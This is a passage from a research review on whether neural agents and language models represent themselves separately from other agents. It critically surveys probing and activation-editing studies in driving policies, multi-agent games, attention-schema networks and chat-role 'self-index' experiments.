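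Editing the agent's model of another agent should often change its own actions too. An agent that expects its partner to take the left door may sensibly take the right one. The test is whether the agent keeps its own goal and acts as it would if the partner's goal had really changed. Huang and colleagues take their replacement values from real runs of the model, which makes this comparison easier.

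### Confounds

If the view is always centred on the agent, "self" means "whatever is in the middle". The agent's position in the image is constant and every other agent appears at x_other − x_self, so the input already mixes information about the two. Immertreu and colleagues' first NetHack agent had a close-up of this kind. An inspector can shift the view, or centre it on another agent, and see whether the "self" label moves with it. A probe on the raw observation should also serve as a baseline, as in Bush and colleagues' experiments.

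When agents share weights, a probe's transfer from one to another can look more meaningful than it is. Developers often train several agents with one network, which each agent runs on its own observations. A probe trained to read the first agent's goal from its activity will probably also read the second agent's goal from the second agent's activity, because the same network produced both. This doesn't show whether either agent represents the other. The right test is whether a probe can read the second agent's goal from the *first* agent's activity. Copies of one policy also tend to behave alike, so disagreements between them are rarer.

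Some agents predict others by running their own policy from the other's point of view. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) designed one such agent in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Its network chooses actions based on the map, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other player's goal. To improve the guess, the agent runs the same network with the two goals swapped and the other player marked as the one to move. It then adjusts the guess until the network's predicted action fits what the other player did.

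During the second kind of run, the input that normally contains the agent's own goal contains the other agent's goal instead. A probe trained while the agent was acting would mislabel that goal as the agent's own. An inspector can tell the two kinds of run apart in this design, but an agent that learned on its own to simulate others might switch between them without any outward sign. The inspector would then have to look for an internal marker of which agent the network was simulating.

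A small network in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same channels to signal its own distress and another agent's. A distress probe on those channels could not distinguish the two without further information.

A probe meant to read a language model's self-model may instead respond to the word "I", which can also refer to a user or a character in a novel. If the probe learns from first-person sentences about the model and third-person sentences about other people, it can separate them by pronoun alone. A fairer test would include quoted speech, first-person text from users and third-person descriptions of the model. The same applies to any self-index, a difference in activity that marks text as belonging to the model's own role in the conversation.

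### A general model and a pointer

A system could pass many of these tests with little knowledge specific to itself. It might have one model of how agents behave, a record of each agent's position and goal, and a pointer to the agent it controls. Raileanu and colleagues' agent is close to this design. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* also defines the self in a way that resembles a pointer, as the visible body whose changes agree with the robot's internal state.

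The pointer contains very little information, since picking out one of ten equally likely agents takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. But the system can't act sensibly without it, because a complete description of ten agents and their goals doesn't determine which of those goals the system should pursue.

Under the definition used here, a general model with a pointer counts as a self-model if the system uses the two together to predict or control what it does. It is a thin self-model, because it may contain nothing about how this agent differs from others. Testing an unusual agent would help distinguish it from a model that has learned the agent's own habits. Suppose 90% of agents take the shorter of two routes, but this one has a worn wheel and takes the longer route 70% of the time. A general model that always predicts the shorter route will be right about this agent 30% of the time, while a model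 that has learned this agent's habit and always predicts the longer route will be right 70% of the time.

The pointer should be tested with its own edit. Moving it to another agent should make the system plan from that agent's position and towards that agent's goal, while the system's representation of each agent should stay the same. If no edit has this effect, the pointer may be built into the wiring, for example if the first input always describes the agent itself. A probe can't learn to read such a pointer, because the pointer's value never varies. The experimenter would have to change which agent the network controls, and a network that wasn't trained on such changes might fail.

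It seems reasonable to count a general model with a pointer as a minimal self-model, and not just a model of other agents put to a second use, because the pointer changes what the system does with the same knowledge. It also seems reasonable to test separately for knowledge specific to the agent. When all the agents run copies of one policy, there is little such knowledge to find, because a good model of how the others choose is also a good model of how the agent itself chooses. The agents differ only in their circumstances, such as positions, memories and current goals.

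## What have tests found in agents that act among other agents?

Probes on agents that act among others can decode some information about both the agent's own future and the others' futures, and they are usually more accurate about the agent's own. It is less clear whether these agents represent themselves differently from everyone else, because most of the experiments tested something else.

### Driving among other cars

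Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, examined three networks that deal with simulated traffic. One policy learned to imitate recorded human drivers, and another learned by reinforcement learning, driving among copies of itself. The third network, SMART, predicts the movements of many vehicles in a scene but doesn't drive any of them. The recordings came from a public dataset from the driverless-car company Waymo, filtered to about 90,000 nine-second scenes.

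The researchers divided the area around the policy's car into an 8×8 grid. They trained separate linear probes for the policy's own car and for surrounding vehicles, to predict which of the 64 cells each would occupy one, two, three or four seconds later. For the imitating policy, macro F1 was above 50% for its own car and below 10% for the others.

The table shows by how many percentage points of macro F1 the probes beat the same kind of probe trained on the raw input, as the policies learned from more scenes.

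| Policy | Vehicle | Seconds ahead | 100 scenes | 1,000 | 10,000 | 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Own | 1 | 8.5 | 15.0 | 16.2 | 17.0 |
| Imitation | Own | 4 | 17.8 | 20.7 | 18.9 | 18.0 |
| Imitation | Others | 1 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| Imitation | Others | 4 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | Own | 1 | 22.1 | 20.0 | 28.9 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | Own | 4 | 12.2 | 15.7 | 27.7 | – |
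| Reinforcement learning | Others | 1 | 4.9 | 7.3 | 5.6 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | Others | 4 | 5.7 | 6.8 | −0.8 | – |

The imitating policy's one-second forecasts of other cars improved with more data up to about 10,000 scenes, roughly where its driving also stopped improving. In the reinforcement-learning policy, forecasts of other cars four seconds ahead ended up slightly worse than the raw-input baseline, while forecasts of its own position stayed far better than it. The reinforcement-learning policy has less information for predicting where another car is heading, because its input covers a single moment of traffic and the imitating policy's covers five.

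Part of the gap between 50% and 10% probably comes from the grid, which is centred on the policy's own car. If each cell is 12.5 metres wide, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves about one cell in a second, so the policy's car will almost always be in one of a few cells near the centre, while another car could be in any of the 64. It would be fairer to measure each vehicle's future position from its current one.

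Forecasts of other cars matter most just before a collision. Jeon and colleagues compared the probability that the probes gave each cell before a crash with that cell's average over whole drives. Two to four seconds before the crash, the imitating policy's signal was weak and spread out. It concentrated around the policy's car only in the last second, too late to avoid the collision. The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern, but it crashed much less often, so there was less data.

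However, all of these drives ended in a crash. If early forecasts help a car avoid collisions, this sample would leave out most drives with early forecasts. Probing the policies in dangerous moments that ended safely would show whether the forecasts came earlier in those cases.

The policies also drove worse when the researchers removed all the other vehicles, which should make driving easier. The cars left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals. The drop in performance was smaller in policies trained on more data. Jeon and colleagues suspect that the representation of the car's own plan collapses when the car is alone, because the training data contain few scenes with a single car.

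**Changing a forecast.** To test whether forecasts of other cars affect the plan, the researchers edited the vector of 128 numbers that represents one surrounding vehicle in an early layer:

g′ = g + (α / |S|) Σ_s w_s

Here w_s is the probe's direction for a chosen cell at future time s, |S| is the number of future times, and α sets the strength of the edit. A separate probe on a later layer then read the plan for the policy's own car. In some scenes, the edit put the other vehicle on the car's planned path to test whether the plan would change to avoid it. In others, the edit replaced a wrong forecast with the right one.

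The decoded plan changed as intended in 36 of 59 scenes for the imitating policy, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning policy and 40 of 64 for SMART. The imitating policy's plan switched to another route in 20 of the 23 scenes that called for it, but sped up in only 4 of the 15 that called for more speed. Correcting a wrong forecast improved the plan in 8 of 16, 5 of 5 and 7 of 13 scenes, respectively. These samples are small, and the researchers compared the edits with random ones in only a few examples. They also measured changes only in the decoded plan, so the experiment doesn't show that the cars would have driven more safely.

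### What the driving data leave open

Jeon and colleagues did not design the study to test whether a policy has distinct codes for itself and for others. These networks give each vehicle its own vector, and the imitating policy has one encoder for its own car and another for the rest. Because the designers built in this separation, finding the car's own future in one vector and another car's future in a different vector doesn't show that the network learned to distinguish them.

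Training a probe on the policy's own vector and testing it on the vectors of other cars would show how much the two representations overlap. The interventions also tested only whether changing the forecast for another car changes the policy's plan. Editing the policy's plan might also change its forecasts for other cars, as it should if the policy expects them to react.

The differences between layers come closest to showing that the network treats its own car separately from others. In the imitating policy trained on 10,000 scenes, one-second forecasts of other cars were 1.6 points better from the early layer than from the late one, while forecasts of its own position were 1.1 points worse. Information about other cars seems to fade slightly as the network computes its action. Any network that outputs only its own car's action might show this pattern, because its last layers need details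 about other traffic only to compute that action.

The SMART results are a reason for caution about the interventions. SMART has no car of its own, so the researchers treated one vehicle in each scene as the self. The edits worked about as often in SMART (63%) as in the two policies that do drive a car (61% and 64%). The experiment detects that one vehicle's expected path affects another's, and a good model of traffic must represent that effect whether or not it drives one of the vehicles.

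It is also unclear whether the imitating policy's probe predicts the policy's own future or a human driver's. The number of training examples suggests that the labels came from the recorded human drives. If so, a good score could mean that the policy represents what it will do, or only what people generally do in that situation. Because training pushes the policy to drive as people do, researchers could distinguish the two only in situations where it drives differently.

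### A partner's goal in a small maze

In an informal experiment, Cao (2026, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*) looked directly for a representation of one agent's goal inside another agent. Cao trained two agents on a 9×7 grid with three corridors. Each agent knew which corridor it had to take but not which one its partner had to take, and both lost points if they collided. Both agents used a modified version of the recurrent network from Bush and colleagues' Sokoban study.

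At the start of an episode, a linear probe on one agent's memory predicted the partner's corridor with a macro F1 of 0.344, about the same as guessing. By the fifth step, the score had risen to 0.903. Cao then added the probe's direction for a different corridor to the memory. This slightly shifted the probabilities of the agent's next actions but hardly changed its route. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random vector, 1.35 times as large.

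Cao suggests that the probe found a direction that predicts the partner's corridor well but that the policy doesn't use. The probe may instead have mostly read the partner's position, since the agent can see its partner move and a partner near the left corridor is probably heading there. A probe on the raw observations might therefore also have improved over the five steps, but Cao doesn't report that baseline.

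The two agents also shared their weights, which Cao regards as a massive confound. As with any copies of one policy, this makes it impossible to tell a model of the partner's choices from a model of the agent's own. But the agent can't learn from the shared weights which corridor the partner has to take in a given episode, because the weights are the same in every episode. The score at the start confirms that the agent didn't yet know.

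Cao then moved on to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The available agents compressed the whole scene into 64 numbers, with no map of the kitchen. Adding the direction for "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points, but Cao couldn't tell whether the agent now represented where the dish was or who was holding it.

### Separate codes in a network that is neither agent

A network can represent two agents separately even when it is neither of them. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, trained transformers to predict the joint output of two simple simulated agents that respond to each other. An ideal observer would hold a belief about each agent, meaning a probability for every hidden state the agent might be in. Linear probes recovered these ideal beliefs about both agents from the transformers almost perfectly, with R² of at least 0.992.

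Keeping the beliefs separate saves space. Suppose there are two agents, each in one of three hidden states, and one agent also has a pending action with three possible values. A joint belief covers 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations and takes 26 numbers, because the probabilities add up to 1. Two separate beliefs, over 3 and 9 possibilities, take 2 + 8 = 10. As agents are added, the joint belief grows exponentially, while the separate beliefs grow only in proportion to the number of agents.

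Ehrlich and colleagues also replaced the transformer's belief about one agent with a belief taken from a different sequence. This moved its predictions about 98% of the way to the right answer for the new belief, although some other pairs of agents were harder to steer. The separation is much cleaner than any shown in a driving policy, but the agents were also far simpler.

Nothing either agent does affects the transformer, so neither belief is the transformer's model of itself. Separate codes can therefore arise just because they are an efficient way to predict a system with several parts. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that *any* process with two streams of output can be described as two agents responding to each other, so a separable code does not even prove that the network is observing two agents.

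### Using oneself to predict others

In 2018, Raileanu and colleagues tested the reverse, whether modelling oneself makes it easier to model others. Their agents inferred another player's goal by running their own policy from that player's point of view. In one game, two players collected coins on a grid. Each had an assigned coin colour hidden from the other, and the pair did best by collecting both assigned colours and avoiding a third.

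Agents that used their own policy in this way picked up more coins of the partner's colour than of the useless colour. Three kinds of comparison agent collected both colours equally often. Two of these could predict the other player's next action about half the time, but didn't learn to use their predictions to tell which coins were worth collecting. In a competitive game about gathering ingredients, the agents that used their own policy beat the comparison agents in 75–80% of games. Across three games, the agents that used their own policy settled on the other player's true goal in about 60–80% of episodes.

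The advantage was smaller in the third game, where one player had to stand on a switch to open a door for the other. An agent can use its own policy to model its partner's only after it has learned both roles. More generally, the method assumes that the other player is just like the agent. Raileanu and colleagues left the case where the players differ for later work.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent's own actions give it evidence about others. If it plays against a copy of itself and finds that it is about to cooperate, it can infer that the copy probably will too. This inference holds only to the extent that the other player resembles the agent.

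### Networks that model their own attention

According to the attention schema theory, associated with the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, the brain has a simplified model of its own attention, which helps it control what it attends to and helps people understand what others are attending to. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested the last of these claims in transformers, whose attention consists of scores for how much each part of the input affects the other parts.

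Researchers trained networks to sort images into two categories, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Some networks also had an attention schema, meaning they learned to predict their own attention scores. This prediction task made up 5% of the training objective.

Each network then acted as a "sender" or a "receiver". The researchers recorded the senders' attention scores and scrambled half of the recordings. They trained only the last part of each receiver to tell genuine recordings from scrambled ones, and froze the rest. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Each figure below is the average of 27 measurements.

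| | Sender has a schema | Sender has none |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver has a schema | 80.9% | 54.6% |
| Receiver has none | 70.6% | 52.8% |

A schema in the receiver raised accuracy by an average of 6 points, and a schema in the sender raised it by 22. Modelling its own attention therefore helped a network judge others a little, but mainly made the network easier for others to judge. The receiver's schema added 10 points when the sender also had one and less than 2 when the sender did not, so a receiver with a schema may be good mostly at recognising networks like itself.

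The larger effect could also come from how the researchers recorded attention scores. Networks with a schema had a component that switched some scores off, and the researchers recorded their scores after this step. They recorded unmodified scores for the other senders. Scores with many zeros may look more different when scrambled. Testing networks that switched scores off but never predicted their own attention would show how much the self-model contributes.

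A schema makes a network more complex, which might help it learn any second task. To check, Farrell and colleagues took networks trained on one pair of image categories and retrained them on another. Those with a schema did no better than those without. This makes a general benefit less likely, but the researchers estimated that the test had only an 11% chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed.

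They also had pairs of networks colour in an image together. Both earned the same reward on each turn:

R = 0.5 × new pixels / (1 + 1.7 × overlapping pixels)

A pair received a reward of 50 for colouring 100 new pixels without overlapping, but a single overlapping pixel cut the reward to 18.5. Neither network could see what the other was about to colour, so predicting this helped. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned an average of 2.04, mixed pairs 1.91 and pairs without a schema 1.76.

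In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema coloured more pixels as training went on, while its partner coloured few. Farrell and colleagues think the schema made the network that had it easier to predict, so the other network could safely colour more. On that reading, the network with the schema was the worse predictor, which counts against the idea that modelling oneself helps in modelling others. Alternatively, the networks may simply have divided the work unevenly, since they shared the reward.

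Farrell and colleagues describe an earlier study by Liu and colleagues that also found better teamwork in networks with an attention schema. A later paper in this line, *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025), uses a schema to manage a transformer's own attention and is not about other agents.

### Becoming easier to predict

Why might a self-model make a network easier for others to predict? Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, suggest that a network which has to predict its own activity learns to make that activity simpler. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, classify small photographs or judge film reviews, and in some cases also to predict the activity of their own hidden layers. The training objective was:

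L = w_c L_c + (w_s / n) ‖â − a‖²

L_c is the classification error, a is the activity of n hidden units, â is the network's prediction of that activity, and w_c and w_s set the importance of each task. The network can reduce the second term by predicting its activity better or by changing the activity to make it easier to predict. Constant activity would be the easiest to predict, but then the network couldn't classify anything.

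In all three tasks, the networks that predicted themselves had a narrower spread of weights in their last layer and scored lower on an estimate of effective complexity. They were generally no more accurate, apart from a small gain on film reviews. When self-prediction counted too heavily, the smallest digit networks failed to learn the digits.

Self-prediction was a very limited kind of self-model here. In the digit networks, the layer that made the predictions received its input directly from the layer it had to predict, so it could in principle have copied that input. Premakumar and colleagues also compared these networks only with networks that had no second task, and a different second task might have simplified them just as much. The study didn't include a second agent, so the claim that simpler networks are easier for other networks to predict remains a proposal.

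The result means that adding a self-model to an agent may also change the rest of the agent. An inspector's probe might then score better because training has simplified the network, rather than because the agent represents more about itself.

### Neurons that respond to both players

A network may also use some of the same units for itself and for another agent. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, a master's dissertation by Robyn Wyrick, looks for such units in small networks that choose moves for Frog in a game with a partner called Toad. Both players have to keep moving for the game to continue. A player who runs out of energy is in "distress" and cannot move on without catching a fly or getting help.

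In one network with 17 neurons in its first layer, four became more active when either player was in distress. One of them had an average activity of 0.005 when neither player was in distress, 0.048 when Frog was, 0.040 when Toad was, and 0.101 when both were. Wyrick compares these neurons to the mirror neurons of monkeys.

The overlap has a simpler explanation, which is that it was already in the input. The input marks distress with the number 9 whichever player is affected, so a neuron that detected 9s on the board would respond to either player's distress, and about twice as strongly when both were in distress.

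The rest of the network also doesn't fit a simple explanation based on empathy. The four neurons fed mainly into the decision to leap, which gets Frog past rough ground. The decision to help Toad depended more on neurons that responded specifically to Toad's distress, although one pathway to that decision combined both kinds of neuron. Wyrick's index of mirroring also peaked early in training and then fell as the network kept improving, much as we would expect from Byrnes's argument about empathy in a learner that keeps getting feedback.

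Wyrick concedes that the network has no agency or identity. It learned from labelled examples of good moves and didn't play the game during training. Its "self" is the player whose moves the labels describe.

Some researchers want to train language-model agents to represent themselves and others more similarly. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) points out that this depends on correctly identifying which representations are about the self and which are about others. If a supposed "self" direction encodes distress in general, moving it closer to the "other" direction might do very little.

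### World models with a place for a teammate

A designer can also give the model of another agent its own place, which would spare an inspector some of the search. Leroy-Stone (2026), in *Dreaming of Others*, proposes a version of Dreamer whose latent state has two parts:

z = [z_env, z_team]

Leroy-Stone proposes a model that reconstructs its observations from z_env and predicts the teammate's next action from z_team, but reports no experiments. Training would reward accurate predictions and discourage abrupt changes in z_team. The actor and critic would both receive z_team, so the agent could simulate how different teammates would behave and plan for each.

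The split would probably divide information about the teammate between z_env and z_team. If the teammate is visible, reconstructing the image requires its position, so the position will tend to end up in z_env alongside the agent's own body. The teammate's habits and intentions would be in z_team. An inspector could check this by swapping in the z_team of a different teammate, which should change the predicted actions but not the reconstructed scene.

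The proposal has no matching part for the agent itself. As in the standard Dreamer, any model of the agent's own choices would be in the actor.

*ToM2Vec* (2026) instead represents both agents in the same space. It trains a language-model agent to produce a fixed number of vectors that match its partner's hidden states, so that the agent can consider what its partner might be thinking before it acts. The agent and its partner are the same model during training because their hidden states have to be comparable. The agent's prediction about its partner therefore has the same form as its own hidden states. As with Raileanu and colleagues' agents, a probe for the agent's own plan might pick up the partner's plan instead.

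## Do language models represent themselves separately from others?

In a 2026 test, 13 of 25 open language models represented messages in the Assistant's role differently from everyone else's, and seven of those 13 used this distinction to answer questions about who wrote what. The distinction depends on a message's role in the conversation, regardless of who wrote it. Earlier work had looked for the model's own viewpoint in stories, which turned out to be poorly suited to finding it.

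### A character's belief and a reader's

Zhu and colleagues used probes to read from Mistral-7B-Instruct both whether a statement was true and whether a character believed it. They presented the first as the belief of "self" and the second as the belief of others. The stories were in the third person, and the "self" was an "oracle", an observer who had seen everything that happened in the story.

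But the model isn't in the story, and nothing about the model affects the oracle's label. Anyone who followed the plot would give the same answer. A probe that detects "true in this story" would score as well as one that detects "I believe this", so the oracle's belief is a reader's viewpoint, not the model's knowledge of itself.

The interventions also give little evidence that the model represents the character and the oracle as separate believers. On stories where the character had missed the change, pushing the activity along the probe direction for the character's belief gave 30% accuracy, compared with 33% for no edit or a random one. Pushing against the oracle's direction raised accuracy to 49%. The 66% reported earlier required a direction that combined both viewpoints. So the direction that best read the character's belief was not, by itself, one the model used.

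In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in three larger models. In their stories, Bob might fill one container with beer while Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model gives every character, container and drink an ordering ID, which encodes whether it came first or second. It stores Carla's ID and her container's ID at the word "coffee". When a question mentions Carla and her container, the model forms the same two IDs, looks back to the word where they are stored, and retrieves "second drink". Another lookback turns "second drink" into "coffee".

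To test this, the researchers used a second story that listed the characters in the opposite order and had different drinks, with "tea" as the right answer. They copied the model's activity at the last token of this story into its run on the original story. In Llama-3-70B, copying from any layer between 34 and 52 changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer", which was wrong for both stories. This makes sense if those layers hold a pointer to the first drink, because beer was the first drink in the original story. After layer 56, the copied activity held the word itself, and the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases.

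If the story says that Bob can observe Carla, the model creates another ID that links the two and uses it to add Carla's actions to what Bob knows. The model therefore assembles part of a character's belief when a question calls for it, so a probe on an earlier word could miss that belief. The mechanism also tells characters apart by their order in the text and has no slot for the model itself.

### One text in three roles

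Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, used neutral descriptions instead of stories. The descriptions, for example of entries in a ledger, were 49 to 65 tokens long and contained no "I" or "you". The researchers put the same text into a conversation as an Assistant message, a User message or a System message, which usually carries a developer's instructions. Only the header and any role-specific formatting from the model's chat template changed. A chat template is the fixed pattern of markers that turns a conversation into one long text.

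For a given layer and token, Li and colleagues describe the activity in role r as:

h_r ≈ c + 1[r = A] u + ε_r

The content, c, is the same in every role. The term 1[r = A] equals 1 for the Assistant and 0 for the other roles, so the model adds the self-index u only to messages in its own role. Everything else goes into ε_r. This applies the earlier idea of a shared code with a marker to messages instead of actions.

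A later part of the network that reads along a direction w picks up a difference of about w · u between the model's own messages and other people's. If w is at right angles to u, the difference is zero, which suits questions whose answer doesn't depend on who wrote the message, such as "what is the last number in the message?" If w lines up with u, the network can use the difference to answer questions about who wrote the message. A model needs u to distinguish messages in this way, but it may have u without ever reading it.

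The researchers measured u in three ways, using 75 texts to fit anything that needed fitting and 75 others for testing.

**Distance.** If D_US is the distance between the User and System versions of a text, and so on for the other pairs, the Assistant's distance ratio is:

R_A = D_US / [(D_AU + D_AS) / 2]

Suppose the User and System versions are 1 unit apart and the Assistant version is 4 units from both. Then R_A is 1 / 4 = 0.25, and the same ratio for the User or the System is 4 / 2.5 = 1.6. A layer has the self-index if the Assistant's ratio is the smallest of the three in at least 80% of the test texts. A model has a self-index if at least one layer beyond the first third of the network has it.

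By this measure, 13 of 25 models from 14 developers have a self-index. The criterion is easier to meet than it sounds, because one role always has the smallest ratio, and it will tend to be the same role each time since the same header comes before every text. If all three roles were equally likely to stand apart, the Assistant would do so in about eight of the 25 models. The size of the difference and whether the model uses it matter more.

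The model predicts the next token at every word of the message. Li and colleagues measured how much these predictions change between the Assistant's role and an outside role, then divided that by how much they change between User and System. The median ratio was 0.46 in models without a self-index, 1.3 in models that had one but didn't recognise their own messages, and 5.1 in models that did. In theory, the ratio for small differences should be about 1/R_A², or 16 when R_A is 0.25. The models closely followed the predicted order, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but the ratio grew somewhat more slowly than the formula implies.

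In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between the model's own role and an outside role kept 99% of its size from the first third of the message to the last, while the difference between the two outside roles kept 50%. For comparison, changing one ordinary word in a sentence before the text, such as "hospital" to "school", produced a difference that kept 39%. So this model keeps a lasting trace of its own role, while most other context fades.

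### Who wrote the message?

Li and colleagues then asked each model whether "you", the user or the system had written the message. They counted a model as recognising its own messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for Assistant messages than for either user or system messages. Seven models passed, all among the 13 with a self-index. If the two properties were unrelated, the probability that all seven would be among those 13 would be C(13, 7) / C(25, 7) = 1,716 / 480,700, or about 0.004.

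That calculation treats the 25 models as independent, although two of the seven are versions of Qwen3.8 and two are versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss. The models counted as recognising their own messages also vary widely in how well they do it. After reasoning, gpt-oss-120b claimed 97% of its own messages and none of the others. EXAONE-4.0.1-32B claimed 17% of its own and up to 5% of the others, which was just enough to count as recognition.

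At the thresholds Li and colleagues used, no model recognises its own messages without a self-index, but Moonlight-16B-A3B comes close. It has no self-index at any layer by the 80% criterion, yet it gave "you" a probability of 0.66 for its own messages and at most 0.59 for others, and its own message scored higher for 136 of the 150 texts. That gap is too small to count as recognition, and Moonlight does have a self-index if the criterion is loosened to 70%.

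Reasoning didn't make up for a missing index. Eight models without an index could reason before answering, but they still claimed at most 8% of their own messages. The pattern was also unrelated to scores on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, so general ability doesn't explain it.

### Editing the mark

At each layer, the researchers found the eight directions along which a text differs most between the Assistant's and the User's role. They then replaced the activity along only those directions:

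x ← x + (yB − xB)Bᵀ

Here x is the activity being edited, y is the activity at the same place when the text had the other role, and B holds the eight directions. For example, if B held only the direction (1, 0), editing x = (3, 5) with y = (−1, 7) would give (−1, 5), so only the first number changes.

Removal gives the model's own message the User's values, and installation gives a User message the Assistant's values. The table shows how much of the gap between the two rates of "you" each edit closed. A removal figure above 100% means the model attributed its own message to itself even less often than it did a User message.

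| Model | "You" for own / User message | Gap closed by removal | Gap closed by installation | Game: removal | Game: installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 80% / 4% | 100% | 65% | 0, 0 | +5, +25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 97% / 0% | 99% | 71% | −41, −4 | 0, 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77% / 0% | 99% | 60% | −53, −36 | +56, +72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99% / 0% | 97% | 52% | –, −100 | –, +20 |
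| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 41% / 9% | 130% | 126% | – | – |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 24% / 5% | 90% | 103% | – | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 38% / 0% | 100% | 9% | −8, 0 | +52, +66 |

Editing eight random directions changed the rate of "you" by at most 15 percentage points, while removal changed it by at least 17. The two effects were close in size only for the models that rarely claimed their own messages before any edit. Under every edit, all the models still answered at least 93% of questions correctly when asked for the last number in the message or the product of two numbers. Huang and colleagues' Isolate score is higher for edits that are selective in this way.

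**The secret-number game.** The last two columns come from a game in which nobody asks the model who wrote a message. One player, the setter, thinks of a number and the other guesses it. A message announces that its writer is the setter. The model should say "Go ahead" if the message is in the Assistant's role and guess a number if it is in the User's role. The columns show the change, in percentage points, in how often the model acted as the setter under two slightly different sets of instructions.

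Li and colleagues ran the edits only where the unedited model kept the roles apart and could answer a simple control question. MiMo and EXAONE failed the first requirement because they usually acted as the setter no matter who had made the announcement, and gpt-oss-120b failed the control question under one set of instructions. In the nine remaining cases, no edit moved the model's role in the wrong direction, and at least one moved it in the right direction. Random edits changed it by at most 2 points.

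The results show that these directions affect more than answers to the attribution question, but that the game doesn't always depend on them. Without reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B stopped claiming its own messages after the edits removed these directions, yet it still acted as the setter in all 100 games under both sets of instructions. It must have had another source of information, perhaps the message header, which the edits didn't change.

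### A role or a self?

The models may be reacting to formatting. All seven that recognise their own messages have a template that adds something to earlier Assistant messages. In five of them it adds an empty reasoning block, and in the two gpt-oss models it adds a tag. Of the 13 models with a self-index, 11 also have a template that adds something to earlier Assistant messages.

Qwen3.8-27B's results depend heavily on formatting. Without the empty block, when the model answered without reasoning, the probability of "you" for its own messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10. The index remained only in the first fifth of the layers, which is too early to count. With reasoning, the index remained at most layers and the model still attributed 63% of its own messages to itself. Hiding the tag in gpt-oss-20b lowered its rate from 77% to 61%.

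Li and colleagues reply that the edits create a claim in a User message, which has none of this formatting. That shows the network uses the edited directions, but not that the mark arises without the formatting, because the installed values come from a run that included it. Better evidence comes from models whose templates add nothing. Phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B carry the index, and in conversations that began with a user request, Gemma-4-31B both carried the index and recognised its own messages.

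Qwen3.8-27B has the index, while Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B, which share its architecture, don't. Li and colleagues suspect that training on agent tasks produces it, since an agent has to keep its own records apart from tool results and documents. But the older models' templates don't add the empty block, so the difference could come from the formatting rather than the training.

A deeper objection is that the models in the test hadn't written any of their "own" messages, because the researchers supplied all the texts. The index marks the Assistant's role rather than who wrote the text. If someone edits a saved conversation and puts invented words in the Assistant's turn, the model should mark those as its own too.

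Li and colleagues accept this and still defend the term "functional self". They say a model has a functional self if it can tell what belongs to its own role from what comes from any other source, and they set subjective experience aside. They argue that a deployed model keeps no other record of what it wrote, so it can rely only on the source that the conversation assigns. They compare the index to a corollary discharge, which nearly all animals have, and say the ability to answer "you" is more like passing the mirror test, which few animals do.

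The comparison with corollary discharge is weak in the most important respect, the source of the signal. A cricket's brain turns down its hearing in response to a signal that comes from the act of chirping itself. The self-index comes from a header, which anyone who controls the format of the conversation can write. Since the self-index changes what the model says and which part it plays in a game, it is reasonable to count it as part of a self-model, but "role index" would be a more accurate name.

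*Mine or Yours?* (2026) uses a method that doesn't rely on a change of role header. Two copies of one model each read a private card with a priority, such as the fastest delivery, and a code word. A link then gives one copy access to the other's internal memory, to test whether the receiving copy claims the other's assignment as its own. Both cards also state the priority of a bystander, Robin, so naming Robin's priority is an error but not a confusion between the copies. In the control, the linked memory comes from a copy that read the same card as the receiver. This separates the effect of different content from the effect of linking any memory.

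### Whose emotions?

A model could distinguish its own messages from other speakers' and still use the same representations for every speaker's mental state. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, tested this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 using dialogues in which each speaker had a randomly chosen emotion. An excited user might talk to a melancholy Assistant, for example. They found directions in the model's activations for the Assistant's emotions and for the user's, and did this separately for each speaker's turns.

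The direction for the Assistant's sadness during the Assistant's turn closely matched the direction for the user's sadness during the user's turn. The directions for the speaker who was waiting also matched each other, but were nearly at right angles to those for the present speaker. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave the same pattern.

Claude has separate representations for the current speaker and the other speaker, but neither is specific to Claude. A probe trained to detect the Assistant's fear during the Assistant's turns would detect the user's fear during the user's turns. An inspector who used it on a whole conversation could easily attribute the user's emotions to the model.

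The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state tied to one character, including emotions the character hides. Their probe picked the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. In ordinary documents, though, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training data. Sofroniew and colleagues think that if Claude does track such a state, it may store the state in a nonlinear form or retrieve it through attention when needed. In other tests, a friend's emotion became readable again in the later layers when the text referred back to her, which resembles how models look up a character's belief.

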